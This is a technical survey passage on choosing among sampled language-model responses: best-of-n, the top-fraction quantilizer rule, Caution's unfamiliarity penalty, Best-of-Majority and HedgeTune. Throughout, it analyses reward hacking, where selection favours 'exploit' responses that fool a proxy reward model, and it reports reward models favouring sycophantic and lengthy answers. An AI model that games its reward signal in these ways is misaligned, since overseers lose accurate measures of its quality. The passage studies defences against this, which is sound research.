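Reward models are trained on comparisons, which provide little information about the size of large reward differences. Under the standard model of annotators' choices, people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time if the reward gap is 5, and 99.995% of the time if it is 10. Telling the two gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons, and Sriraman and Block note that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. They also object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks.

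Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general argument that places two conditions on any measure of a model's quality. First, if the model and its opponent each have only one possible response, the measure must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's response. Second, if we mix two models, two sets of prompts or two opponents, the mixture's value must be the average of the two separate values, weighted by their shares of the mixture. They prove that the only measures that meet both conditions are those that apply an increasing function to the preference probability and average the result over prompts and pairs of responses. The ordinary win rate is the case where the function leaves the probability unchanged.

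This supports the ordinary win rate less than it may seem to, because the average reward can belong to the same family. Under the standard model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so averaging the log-odds gives the average reward minus a constant. The theorem rules out average reward only where the standard model fails. Such failures may be common, since the model makes strong predictions. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time.

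Sriraman and Block's own analysis also assumes that preferences follow a consistent ranking of all responses, because they define the response with the higher true reward as the winner. Annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A would violate this assumption.

### Pairwise error and the E_M divergence

We measure the pairwise error ε_pw by drawing two responses independently from π_ref and comparing their order under the proxy with their order under the true reward. A pair counts as 1 if the orders are opposite, as ½ if only one of the two rewards ties them, and as 0 otherwise. ε_pw is the average over all pairs. In the toy example, the proxy misorders a pair only if exactly one of the two responses is an exploit, so ε_pw = 2 · 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.02.

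A small pairwise error doesn't imply a small squared error, or vice versa. A proxy that equals ten times the true reward has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error. Conversely, if most responses have almost the same true reward, tiny errors in the scores can scramble their order. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not protect expected reward when rewards are unbounded, because a few misordered responses may differ enormously in value.

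The other quantity they use is the E_M divergence, which measures how much of a target policy lies beyond a given density ratio M:

E_M(π_target‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[max(0, π_target(y)/π_ref(y) − M)].

The E_M divergence is the share of the target's probability that no policy with density ratios of at most M can reproduce. In the toy example, a policy that always returns an excellent response has a density ratio of 25 on 4% of the model's output. Its E_M divergence is 0.04 · (25 − M) for M up to 25, which gives 0.8 for M = 5 and 0.2 for M = 20, and zero for larger M.

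### Why tuned best-of-n does well

For best-of-n, Sriraman and Block prove that regret in win rate satisfies

Regret ≲ n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π_target‖π_ref), with M = n/log(1/ε_pw).

The proof compares best-of-n with a version of the target whose density ratios are capped at M. Capping lowers the target's win rate by at most E_M. As in the proof for expected reward, best-of-n does at least as well under the proxy as a rule that imitates the capped target with the same n draws. This rule fails with probability about e^(−n/M), which equals ε_pw for this choice of M. Density ratios are at most M for the capped target and n for best-of-n, so they magnify the proxy's ordering mistakes by at most those factors, which adds (M + n) · ε_pw.

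Since E_M is at most C/(4M), where C is the target's coverage, the best n gives a win-rate regret of order √(C · ε_pw), which matches the lower bound for any rule up to logarithms. The corresponding bound for expected reward was (Cε²)^(1/3), well above the lower bound of √(Cε²).

The matching lower bound comes from a case where the proxy gives every response the same score, and the true reward is 1 on a small set of responses and 0 elsewhere. For any selection rule, we can choose this set so that it makes up 1% of the model's output and the rule at most doubles its probability. A target policy that makes these responses 20 times as likely returns them 20% of the time, while the rule returns them at most 2% of the time. The regret in win rate is half the difference here, so at least 0.09. The pairwise error is just under 0.01, because a pair counts only when exactly one response is in the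 set, and then counts as ½. In general, every rule has a case where its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M.

Best-of-n also uses close to the fewest possible samples. Suppose the proxy is perfect and the only good responses make up 5% of the model's output. The probability that n draws contain none of them is 0.95ⁿ, and the regret is then ½. Any rule therefore needs at least 77 draws to bring its average regret down to 0.01.

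These results concern best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The term n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) grows with n, which allows performance to decline as n increases. This happens in the toy example, where the win rate of best-of-n peaks at 0.787 for n = 10 and then falls.

### The top-fraction rule

Sriraman and Block's remedy separates the number of samples from the strength of selection, which M now controls.

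1. Draw n responses from π_ref and compute the proxy reward of each.
2. Rank them by proxy reward, breaking ties at random.
3. Divide n by M and round up to get k.
4. Return one of the k highest-ranked responses, each with probability 1/k.

For example, with n = 100 and M = 20, the rule picks at random from the top five. When n is no larger than M, k is 1 and the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

The density ratio never exceeds M, however large n is. On average, a response y appears n · π_ref(y) times among the draws, and the rule returns each draw with probability at most 1/k, so the chance of returning y is at most (n/k) · π_ref(y). Since k is at least n/M, this is at most M · π_ref(y).

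The randomness in step 4 is essential. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to the older idea behind this rule, asks why one shouldn't return the option at the 95th percentile every time. With many samples, that would concentrate the output in a very thin band of scores, where the density ratios would grow without limit. An exploit in that band would come up repeatedly.

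As n grows, the rule approaches the policy π_M, which draws from the model's output but keeps only the highest-scoring 1/M of it. Sriraman and Block derive this policy from a penalized objective, as Huang and colleagues did for the chi-squared rule. For scores between 0 and 1, the objective is

E_{y∼π}[r̂(y)] − E_M(π‖π_ref).

There is no penalty while a response's ratio is below M. Once the ratio reaches M, adding more probability to that response incurs a penalty of 1 per unit, and the proxy reward can never rise by more than that. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring responses to a ratio of M until it runs out of probability, which covers exactly the top 1/M of the model's output. Every response above the cut-off gets the same ratio, whereas softmax and chi-squared weights keep rising with the score.

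### What the guarantee covers

For the top-fraction rule, Sriraman and Block prove that

Regret ≲ E_M(π_target‖π_ref) + M · ε_pw + 1/n.

The argument follows the one for best-of-n. Capping the target's density ratio at M lowers its true win rate by at most E_M. The capped target and the rule both have density ratios of at most M, so the true and proxy win rates of each differ by at most M · ε_pw. The remaining term is the difference in proxy win rate between the capped target and the rule.

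Of all policies with density ratios of at most M, π_M has the highest proxy win rate. Its response beats any reference draw from outside the top 1/M, and on average it wins half the time against a draw from inside, so its proxy win rate is 1 − 1/(2M). With n samples, the rule achieves

1 − (k + 1)/(2(n + 1)),

which is less than 1/(n + 1) below that limit. For M = 20 the limit is 0.975, and 100 samples already give 0.970.

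Rounding causes small dips in the proxy win rate. At M = 20, increasing n from 20 to 21 raises k from 1 to 2 and lowers the win rate from 0.952 to 0.932. A multiple of M is a better choice for n.

The bound never weakens as n grows, so the rule is scaling-monotonic. However, the term M · ε_pw allows for reward hacking at any n, and the rule only keeps this term from growing with n. Sriraman and Block's claim that the rule provably eliminates reward hacking is therefore too strong. If M is too large, the measured win rate can still fall as n increases.

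The guarantee above applies to win rate against the reference policy. Many benchmarks instead compare responses with those of a stronger model, such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their results to this case, but with E_M and M · ε_pw multiplied by L, the largest density ratio between the opponent and the reference policy. A much stronger model writes many answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, so L may be enormous and the guarantee useless. Whether the bound needs this factor is an open question.

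The sampling term also grows from 1/n to √(M/n), because the opponent's scores may cluster around the cut-off, and a small error in the cut-off would then affect many comparisons. At M = 20, reducing √(M/n) to 0.1 takes 2,000 samples.

### The toy example at different values of M

The table gives the top-fraction rule's results for large n. The win rates compare the true reward of the rule's output with that of a single draw from the reference policy.

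| M | Top fraction | Chance of excellent | Chance of exploit | Expected true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.444 | 0.640 |
| 3.33 | 30% | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.607 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.610 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.620 | 0.810 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.493 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

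Whether M = 5 or M = 20 is better depends on the measure. Moving from M = 5 to M = 20 replaces good responses with excellent ones but also makes exploits four times as common. Expected true reward rises from 0.61 to 0.64 because each excellent response has a true reward 0.2 higher than a good one. The win rate falls from 0.823 to 0.785 because exploits lose almost every comparison, and the gain from replacing good responses, which win 83.5% of the time, with excellent ones, which win 98%, is too small to make up for this.

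This preference can easily reverse. If an exploit had a true reward of −1 instead of 0, expected true reward would be 0.56 at M = 5 and 0.44 at M = 20, but the win rates would stay the same. Win rate alone is therefore a poor measure when a rare response could do serious harm.

The top-fraction rule does better than the chi-squared rule on both measures when both rules are at their best settings, with an expected true reward of 0.640 against 0.600 and a win rate of 0.827 against 0.811. It does better because it gives exploits no more weight than excellent responses.

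A large M removes the advantage, since the top 1% of scores consists entirely of exploits. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly shows that an agent that chooses at random among states with a high observed reward does well if states with a truly high reward far outnumber those with a corrupted one. In the toy example, excellent responses outnumber exploits four to one in the top 5%.

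Increasing n raises expected true reward when M suits the reward model and lowers it otherwise. At M = 20, expected true reward rises from 0.58 for n = 20 to 0.61 for n = 100 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. At M = 100, it is 0.292 for n = 100, where the rule is the same as best-of-100, and falls towards zero as n grows. The bound still holds at M = 100, but it guarantees nothing because M · ε_pw is about 2.

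### Where the chi-squared rule falls behind

Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's regret in win rate can exceed that of the top-fraction rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even when both use their best settings. The following case has the same structure as their proof.

| Type | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.099 | 0.05 | 1 |
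| Exploit | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

With M = 10, the top-fraction rule gives every excellent response and every exploit the same weight, so it returns an exploit 1% of the time. At the chi-squared rule's best strength β, where the cut-off is 0, an exploit gets 20 times the weight of an excellent response, and the rule returns an exploit 17% of the time. A smaller β makes exploits more common, and a larger one makes the rule return some ordinary responses. Against a target that always returns an excellent response, the regret in win rate is 0.0095 for the top-fraction rule, about 0.045 for best-of-n at n = 38, and 0.16 for the chi-squared rule.

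This is consistent with the proof by Huang and colleagues that the chi-squared rule is optimal for expected reward, because their guarantee depends on the squared error. The proxy in this example orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but its values are badly wrong, with a mean squared error of 0.32. The term √(Cε²) is then about 1.8. Regret cannot exceed 1, so their theorem gives no useful bound here.

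The failure also disappears if we rescale the scores without changing their order. If the proxy gave ordinary responses 0.5, excellent ones 0.99 and exploits 1, the chi-squared rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would return an exploit only 1% of the time. A user who trusts the ranking but not the numbers could therefore replace each score with its percentile before applying the rule. Percentiles are evenly spread, so linear weights would then make no response more than twice as likely as it would be under an even choice among the same responses. But when the numerical scores are accurate, percentiles discard real differences in quality.

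The gap between the rules is therefore large only when scores are poorly scaled, so that exploits score far above excellent responses and excellent responses score only slightly above ordinary ones. In the toy example, where the steps between scores are more even, the two rules' best win rates differ by less than 0.02.

### Earlier work on the same idea

Sriraman and Block report no experiments. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when nobody needs a guarantee that holds for every n, because the top-fraction rule still requires tuning M. They also suggest the rule may be too conservative in practice.

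The rule has a precedent in AI safety research. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks a random action from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the trusted distribution directly. This is the cap on the density ratio with M = 10, and the bound holds for any nonnegative cost, even one the agent's designers don't know. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

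MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The same concern applies to selecting a response one reasoning step at a time, because the caps at each step multiply. With M = 5 at each of ten steps, a complete response can become almost 10 million times as likely as under the reference policy.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization gives the best worst-case performance if the proxy may greatly overrate actions but can underrate them only to a limited extent. If the proxy may underrate actions without limit, imitating the trusted distribution has a better guarantee.

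Carey also tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed proxy reward. In the task of making a one-legged robot hop, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this proxy fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In all three environments, they outperformed agents that maximized the proxy, but a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so using the proxy to select demonstrations didn't help there.

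## Lowering the score of unfamiliar or rare responses

Softmax, chi-squared and top-fraction selection use only the scores, so they cannot distinguish an exploit from an excellent response with the same score. Two other methods also take into account how typical a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* introduces Caution, which subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Best-of-Majority discards final answers that the language model rarely gives. Neither method randomizes the choice, so both depend on exploits being less typical than good responses.

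### How caution measures unfamiliarity

Caution trains a small network, the predictor, to predict what the reward model computes internally about a response. The predictor is trained only on typical responses, so its errors should be larger on unusual ones, and Caution penalizes responses with large errors. This reverses the "curiosity" bonus from reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where such a predictor fails.

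The preparation takes four steps.

1. Collect prompts and draw responses to them from π_ref. The researchers used up to 5,000 examples from the training problems of GSM8K.
2. Run the reward model on each response and record T(y), the list of numbers at an intermediate layer. The main experiments used the tenth layer.
3. Train the predictor so that its output P(y) is close to T(y), by minimizing the average of ‖P(y) − T(y)‖². The reward model itself stays fixed.
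4. Rescale both the proxy reward and the prediction error to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a separate set of responses.

At selection time, the rule returns the candidate with the highest

r̂(y) − β · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

The training needs no human labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

The experiments set the penalty's strength with a mixing weight w, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. This implies a combined score of (1 − w) × reward − w × error, so β = w/(1 − w). The paper's list of settings gives w = 0.8, but its text gives 0.2. The main results match those for 0.8, which makes β = 4 and gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward.

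### The linear theory

*From Curiosity to Caution* compares the two selection rules in a simplified model with a fixed prompt. Each response is a list of numerical features that follow bell curves centred on zero. The true reward depends linearly on a few familiar features, and the proxy adds an error that depends linearly on the remaining, unfamiliar ones. The proof also needs the familiar and unfamiliar features to be uncorrelated, although the theorem does not list this condition.

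Let σ_r and σ_e be the standard deviations of the true reward and the error, and let m_n be the average highest value of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 2.5 for n = 100. A selector that knew the true reward would achieve σ_r · m_n on average. Best-of-n achieves

σ_r · m_n / √(1 + σ_e²/σ_r²).

If the two standard deviations are equal, best-of-n gets 71% of the possible gain at every n, so its true reward keeps rising with n. The noise in this case is independent, and Gao and colleagues had already argued that independent noise cannot make the true reward decline. The theory therefore doesn't model the rise and fall that caution is supposed to prevent.

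For the pessimistic rule, let u(y) be the overall size of a response's unfamiliar features. The error is at most s · u(y), where s is the proxy's sensitivity to those features. Suppose we subtract β · u(y) from each score, with β at least s. The lowered score then never exceeds the true reward, so

true reward of the selected response ≥ its lowered score ≥ lowered score of the truly best response.

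The response with the highest true reward is on average no more unfamiliar than any other, because a response's unfamiliar features are independent of its true reward. The error in its score also averages to zero, so its lowered score is on average β · E[u(y)] below its true reward. The regret is therefore at most β · E[u(y)] for any n. Since the best achievable reward increases without limit as n grows, the fraction of it that the pessimistic rule obtains approaches 100%, while the fraction that best-of-n obtains stays fixed.

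How large n must be for this advantage to appear depends on the number of unfamiliar features. With σ_r = σ_e = β = 1 and n = 100, the best achievable reward is 2.5 and best-of-n gets 1.8. The pessimistic rule gets at least 2.2 if there is a single unfamiliar feature. If there are 1,000 and only one affects the proxy, the penalty is close to 32 for every response. Its small variations barely predict the error and act as extra noise, so the pessimistic rule gets about 1.6. It would overtake best-of-n only at values of n far too large for practical use.

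The other half of the theory shows that prediction error can measure u(y). If unfamiliar features never appear in the training examples, gradient-based training doesn't change the predictor's weights on them. These weights keep their random starting values, which differ from the target's, so the error grows with the size of the unfamiliar features.

Two of these assumptions don't match the method used in the experiments. The proof assumes a target network with random weights, but the method uses features from the reward model, which performed much better. The experiments also trained the predictor on the reference policy's responses, which include some unusual ones. A type of exploit that makes up 1% of those responses would appear about 50 times in 5,000 training examples, so the method works only if the predictor learns such cases poorly.

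### Experiments with caution

The researchers generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, an older reward model built on the DeBERTa language model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

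| Score used for selection | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Caution made the decline much smaller but didn't remove it, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell by 7.5 points. The paper's headline 15.5% improvement on GSM8K is a relative figure that compares caution at its best n with best-of-n at n = 512. When both use 512 samples, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

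The penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward combined on both harder datasets, and adding the reward gained only about one point on GSM8K. Most of the benefit therefore came from preferring familiar responses rather than from the reward model.

The reward model's weakness may explain this. *One Bias After Another* tested what appears to be the same model on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions of similar length, and it chose no better than chance. It chose correct solutions much more often when they were padded to more than twice the length. On a general benchmark, the rank correlation between its scores and response length was 0.61. Almost any sensible second criterion could improve on such a reward model for mathematics, so these results provide little evidence about how much caution would add to a good one.

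Formatting probably accounts for part of the gain too. The prompt told the model to put its final answer after a particular marker. In the paper's main example, a long, wrong solution without the marker ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. The researchers also note that on easy problems, where most responses contain the right answer, the penalty at least filters out badly formatted ones. A simple program could also do this, but they report no comparison with a format check or majority voting.

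They compared different weights and tested the older curiosity technique, in which the target is a network with random weights. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Weight w on the penalty | Best n, reward-model target | Best n, random target | n = 512, reward-model target | n = 512, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
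| 0.6 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Any weight of 0.6 or more nearly eliminates the decline when the target consists of reward-model features. With a random target, no weight gives higher accuracy than the best achieved using the reward alone.

More accurate predictors did not detect unusual responses better. Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the training error of simplified ones, but their accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2% compared with 81.3 to 82.2%. The researchers attribute this to very capable predictors also reproducing the features of unusual responses. In a small test with 100 problems and 100 responses to each, taking the features from the tenth layer instead of the second raised accuracy with all the responses from 77% to 84%.

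In another test on GSM8K, caution was less prone to reward hacking than softmax and chi-squared selection. Combining it with either of them gave about the same stability as caution alone.

### Keeping only answers that recur

In mathematics, many differently worded solutions end in the same answer, so we can measure how common an answer is by counting the solutions that reach it. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines these counts with the reward. The method may submit k answers and succeeds if any is right, a measure known as pass@k. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary case of selecting a single answer.

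1. Draw n responses from π_ref and group those whose final answers are equivalent.
2. Discard every group that makes up less than a minimum share of the n responses.
3. Give each remaining group the average proxy reward of its responses.
4. Return the k answers with the highest rewards, or all of them if fewer than k remain.

Suppose that 100 responses to a problem give five different answers.

| Answer | Times given | Average score | Count × score | Correct? |
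|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 0.55 | 25.3 | No |
| B | 30 | 0.80 | 24.0 | Yes |
| C | 18 | 0.60 | 10.8 | No |
| D | 5 | 0.70 | 3.5 | No |
| E | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

Majority voting returns A, the most common answer. Weighted voting, which multiplies counts by scores, also returns A. Selecting the highest-scoring answer returns E. Best-of-Majority with a minimum share of 3% discards E and returns B. Any minimum above 1% and up to 30% gives the same result, while a higher minimum leaves only A.

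More samples make the filter more reliable. An answer with a true probability of 1% reaches a 3% share in 8% of batches of 100 responses, but almost never in batches of 1,000. One with a true probability of 5% falls short of a 3% share in 12% of batches of 100 and in less than 0.2% of batches of 1,000.

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) instead resamples repeatedly from the responses already drawn, applies best-of-n to each batch and returns the answer that wins most often. With batches of 10 from the responses above, B would win 88% of the time and E 10%. The method did better than best-of-n, majority voting and a weighted version of best-of-n in most of 30 experimental settings. It also works only when final answers can be matched.

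### Why voting and best-of-n can fail at large n

Huang and colleagues use "scaling-monotonic" for a guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows. Di and colleagues define the term formally. For a fixed prompt, k and coverage, a rule is scaling-monotonic if its regret falls below any chosen level once n is large enough and the reward model's mean squared error ε² is small enough. The same limit on ε² must work for every larger n.

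Majority voting fails this test because it ignores the reward, so a wrong answer that is more common than the right one wins however many samples we draw. Weighted voting can fail even with a perfect reward model. If the right answer has a probability of 10% and an answer worth half marks has a probability of 40%, their weighted votes approach 0.10 and 0.20, so the half-marks answer wins. Weighted voting would choose correctly if every wrong answer scored exactly zero.

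Best-of-n fails because a reward model with a small mean squared error can still make large errors on rare answers, which best-of-n is more likely to draw and select as n grows. Di and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret is at least of order √(nε²/k), capped at a constant, so even when ε is tiny, a large enough n raises the worst-case regret to that cap.

### The guarantee for Best-of-Majority

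Requiring a minimum share limits the error in the score of any answer that meets it. An answer with probability p contributes p times its squared error to the mean squared error ε², so its error is at most ε/√p.

The theorem assumes that exactly one answer is correct and has a true reward of 1. The coverage C is then 1 divided by the probability of that answer under π_ref. With a minimum share of 3/(4C), Di and colleagues prove that

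Regret ≤ ε_opt + √(4Cε²/k) + 5C · e^(−n/(32C)),

where ε_opt is the proxy's error on the correct answer.

The last term bounds the chance that the observed shares are misleading. When they aren't, the filter keeps the correct answer and removes every answer with a probability below 1/(4C). If the rule still doesn't submit the correct answer, k other answers that passed the filter must have scores at least as high. Each has a probability of at least 1/(4C), so their squared errors add up to at most 4Cε². The smallest of the k errors is therefore at most √(4Cε²/k), which gives the middle term. Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks as n grows, so the rule is scaling-monotonic.

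No rule can do better by more than a constant factor when C is at least 2k. Di and colleagues show this by constructing 2k answers with equal probabilities and scores, only one of which is best. Because nothing distinguishes these answers, any rule that submits k of them misses the best one at least half the time.

For k = 1, best-of-n with a well-chosen n already achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, because there is only one correct answer. Best-of-Majority removes the need to tune n, but the minimum share in the theorem depends on the probability of the correct answer, which users normally don't know. The required n can also be large. If the correct answer has a probability of 4% and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 5,000 samples and bounds the regret by roughly ε_opt + 0.1.

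The rule can work well even where the theorem is uninformative. If the four response types in the toy example were four final answers, the minimum share from the theorem would be 3%, which lies between the exploit's probability of 1% and the excellent answer's 4%. The expected true reward would be about 0.69 for n = 100 and 0.79 for n = 1,000, close to the maximum of 0.8, whereas the top-fraction rule reached 0.640 at best. But if the exploit had a probability of 4% and the excellent answer 1%, any minimum share low enough to keep the excellent answer would also keep the exploit, which scores higher. At best, the rule would then return the good answer, whose true reward is 0.6.

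### Results on mathematics problems

Di and colleagues generated solutions with Qwen3-4B and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model. They drew 2,000 responses per problem for GSM8K and 500 per problem for MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer and with ten.

| Minimum share | AIME24, k = 1 | AIME24, k = 10 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 10 | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 10 |
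|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-n) | 53.3 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| 0.3% | 56.7 | 73.3 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.5% | 53.3 | 70.0 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 85.3 | 92.4 |
| 1.5% | 50.0 | 60.0 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Majority voting | 36.7 | 60.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 |

With 500 samples, a minimum share of 0.3% removes only answers that occur once. This alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.6% to 86.0%, most of the total gain. The best-of-n baseline apparently also averaged the scores for each answer. Averaging evens out the scores of common answers but can't correct a score that is high by chance when the answer occurs only once, so this baseline may be especially prone to selecting such answers.

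Majority voting, which uses no reward model, reached 86.4% on MATH-500, one point below the best setting. It fell far behind on AIME24, because the most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the results for different minimum shares differ by only one or two problems when k = 1.

A strict filter hurts performance when several answers are allowed. With a minimum share of 1.5%, submitting ten answers per AIME24 problem scored 60.0%, the same as submitting two. The filter had already removed the correct answer to some problems that best-of-n solved within ten attempts.

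The researchers also varied n from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24. Best-of-n tended to get worse as n grew, while Best-of-Majority changed little and beat both baselines from n = 200 onwards. They set the minimum share to 0.5%, except at n = 100, where they raised it to 1.5% because 0.5% would have removed nothing. The overall conclusion was the same with a weaker, general-purpose reward model. With a smaller language model, Best-of-Majority matched best-of-n on GSM8K and beat it on the other two datasets.

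### When rarity is a poor guide

Both methods assume that the reward model is least reliable on unusual responses. This is reasonable, since a reward model is more likely to make errors on kinds of responses that were rare in its training data. But reward models also make systematic mistakes on ordinary text, which a measure of familiarity can't detect.

*One Bias After Another* found such mistakes in all five reward models it tested. Some newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had acquired the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Adding an expression of uncertainty before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise judge correctly, the models favoured responses that agreed with the user in 24 to 63% of cases.

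Language models often produce long answers, confident answers and agreement with the user. A predictor trained on their output will therefore have low error on such responses, and a wrong answer suggested by the user could easily recur in a third of the samples. Caution would penalize these responses only slightly, and Best-of-Majority would keep them.

Another way to measure uncertainty is by how much several reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors.

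The premise also fails when the correct answer is rare. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draw eight solutions to each problem in AIME25, another competition set. At least one solution was right 61.4% of the time, but majority voting chose a right answer only 45.9% of the time. Best-of-8, using the same AceMath reward model as the Best-of-Majority experiments, was right 40.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to read all eight attempts and write a new solution. These new solutions were right 50.0% of the time.

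The order reversed when the language model was weaker. When the same Qwen3 model answered without its usual reasoning, it solved 11.8% of AIME24 problems with one sample. Majority voting over eight samples solved 18.1%, and best-of-8 with a larger AceMath model solved 26.3%. A recurrence filter would be risky here because a correct answer with a probability of 12% appears at least once among eight samples 64% of the time, but at least twice only 25% of the time.

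Best-of-Majority therefore suits problems with short, checkable answers, a model that gets them right reasonably often and a budget of hundreds of samples. It doesn't apply directly to essays, advice or proofs, where almost every response is unique, so a minimum share above 1/n would discard nearly all of them. Embedding similarity, as in MBR-BoN, is one substitute for exact matching.

Caution does not require matching answers, so it could rank essays or proofs, but the published experiments cover only reasoning tasks with definite answers. It is best suited to tasks where good responses follow a common form and exploits depart from it. Like MBR-BoN, it may penalize a correct proof that uses an unusual method.

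## Setting how hard to select, overall and for each prompt

Every selection rule has a setting that controls its strength: n for best-of-n, τ for softmax weights, β for the penalties and M for the top fraction. The theorems suggest values for some of these, but the formulas depend on quantities users rarely know, such as the reward model's error. The most reliable alternative is to collect true rewards for some responses and find the setting at which quality peaks. Several newer methods use only the proxy rewards, which avoids labelling but requires an assumption about where the reward model is wrong.

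### When true reward has a single peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* considers any rule whose expected proxy reward and KL divergence both rise with its setting. Reward hacking occurs if raising the setting past some value, which the paper calls the hacking threshold, lowers the expected true reward while the other two keep rising.

To locate it, they replace each proxy reward with its percentile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u. The best of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

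T(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In the researchers' example, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so true reward rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. With g scaled to a maximum of 1, T(n) is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 and n = 13, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

More generally, if g rises and then falls, T(n) has at most one peak. If that peak lies below n = 1, selection does harm from the start. Going from one draw to two helps only if the higher-scoring of two random responses is better on average. How T(n) behaves at very large n depends on whether true reward is rising or falling at the top of the ranking.

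The paper's main theorem is too broad because it covers every bounded true reward, whereas a single turning point requires g itself to change direction at most once. Suppose that responses are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. T(n) rises from 0.49 to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 at around n = 460, and then climbs towards 1.

### HedgeTune

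At a peak, the derivative of T(n) is zero. Differentiating n·uⁿ⁻¹ with respect to n gives the equation that the researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves for best-of-n:

∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n · log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. For n = 12 this is the 92nd percentile, so a slightly larger n moves probability from responses below it to responses above it. The equation holds when the true reward gained above the percentile equals the true reward lost below it. The algorithm has four steps.

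1. Collect a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards can come from people, an answer checker or a stronger model.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile in the set.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate the integral by summing over the labelled responses.
4. Adjust n by a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, until the sum is zero, then round to a whole number.

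For the report's toy example, the equation gives n = 12.46, which rounds to the best value of 12.

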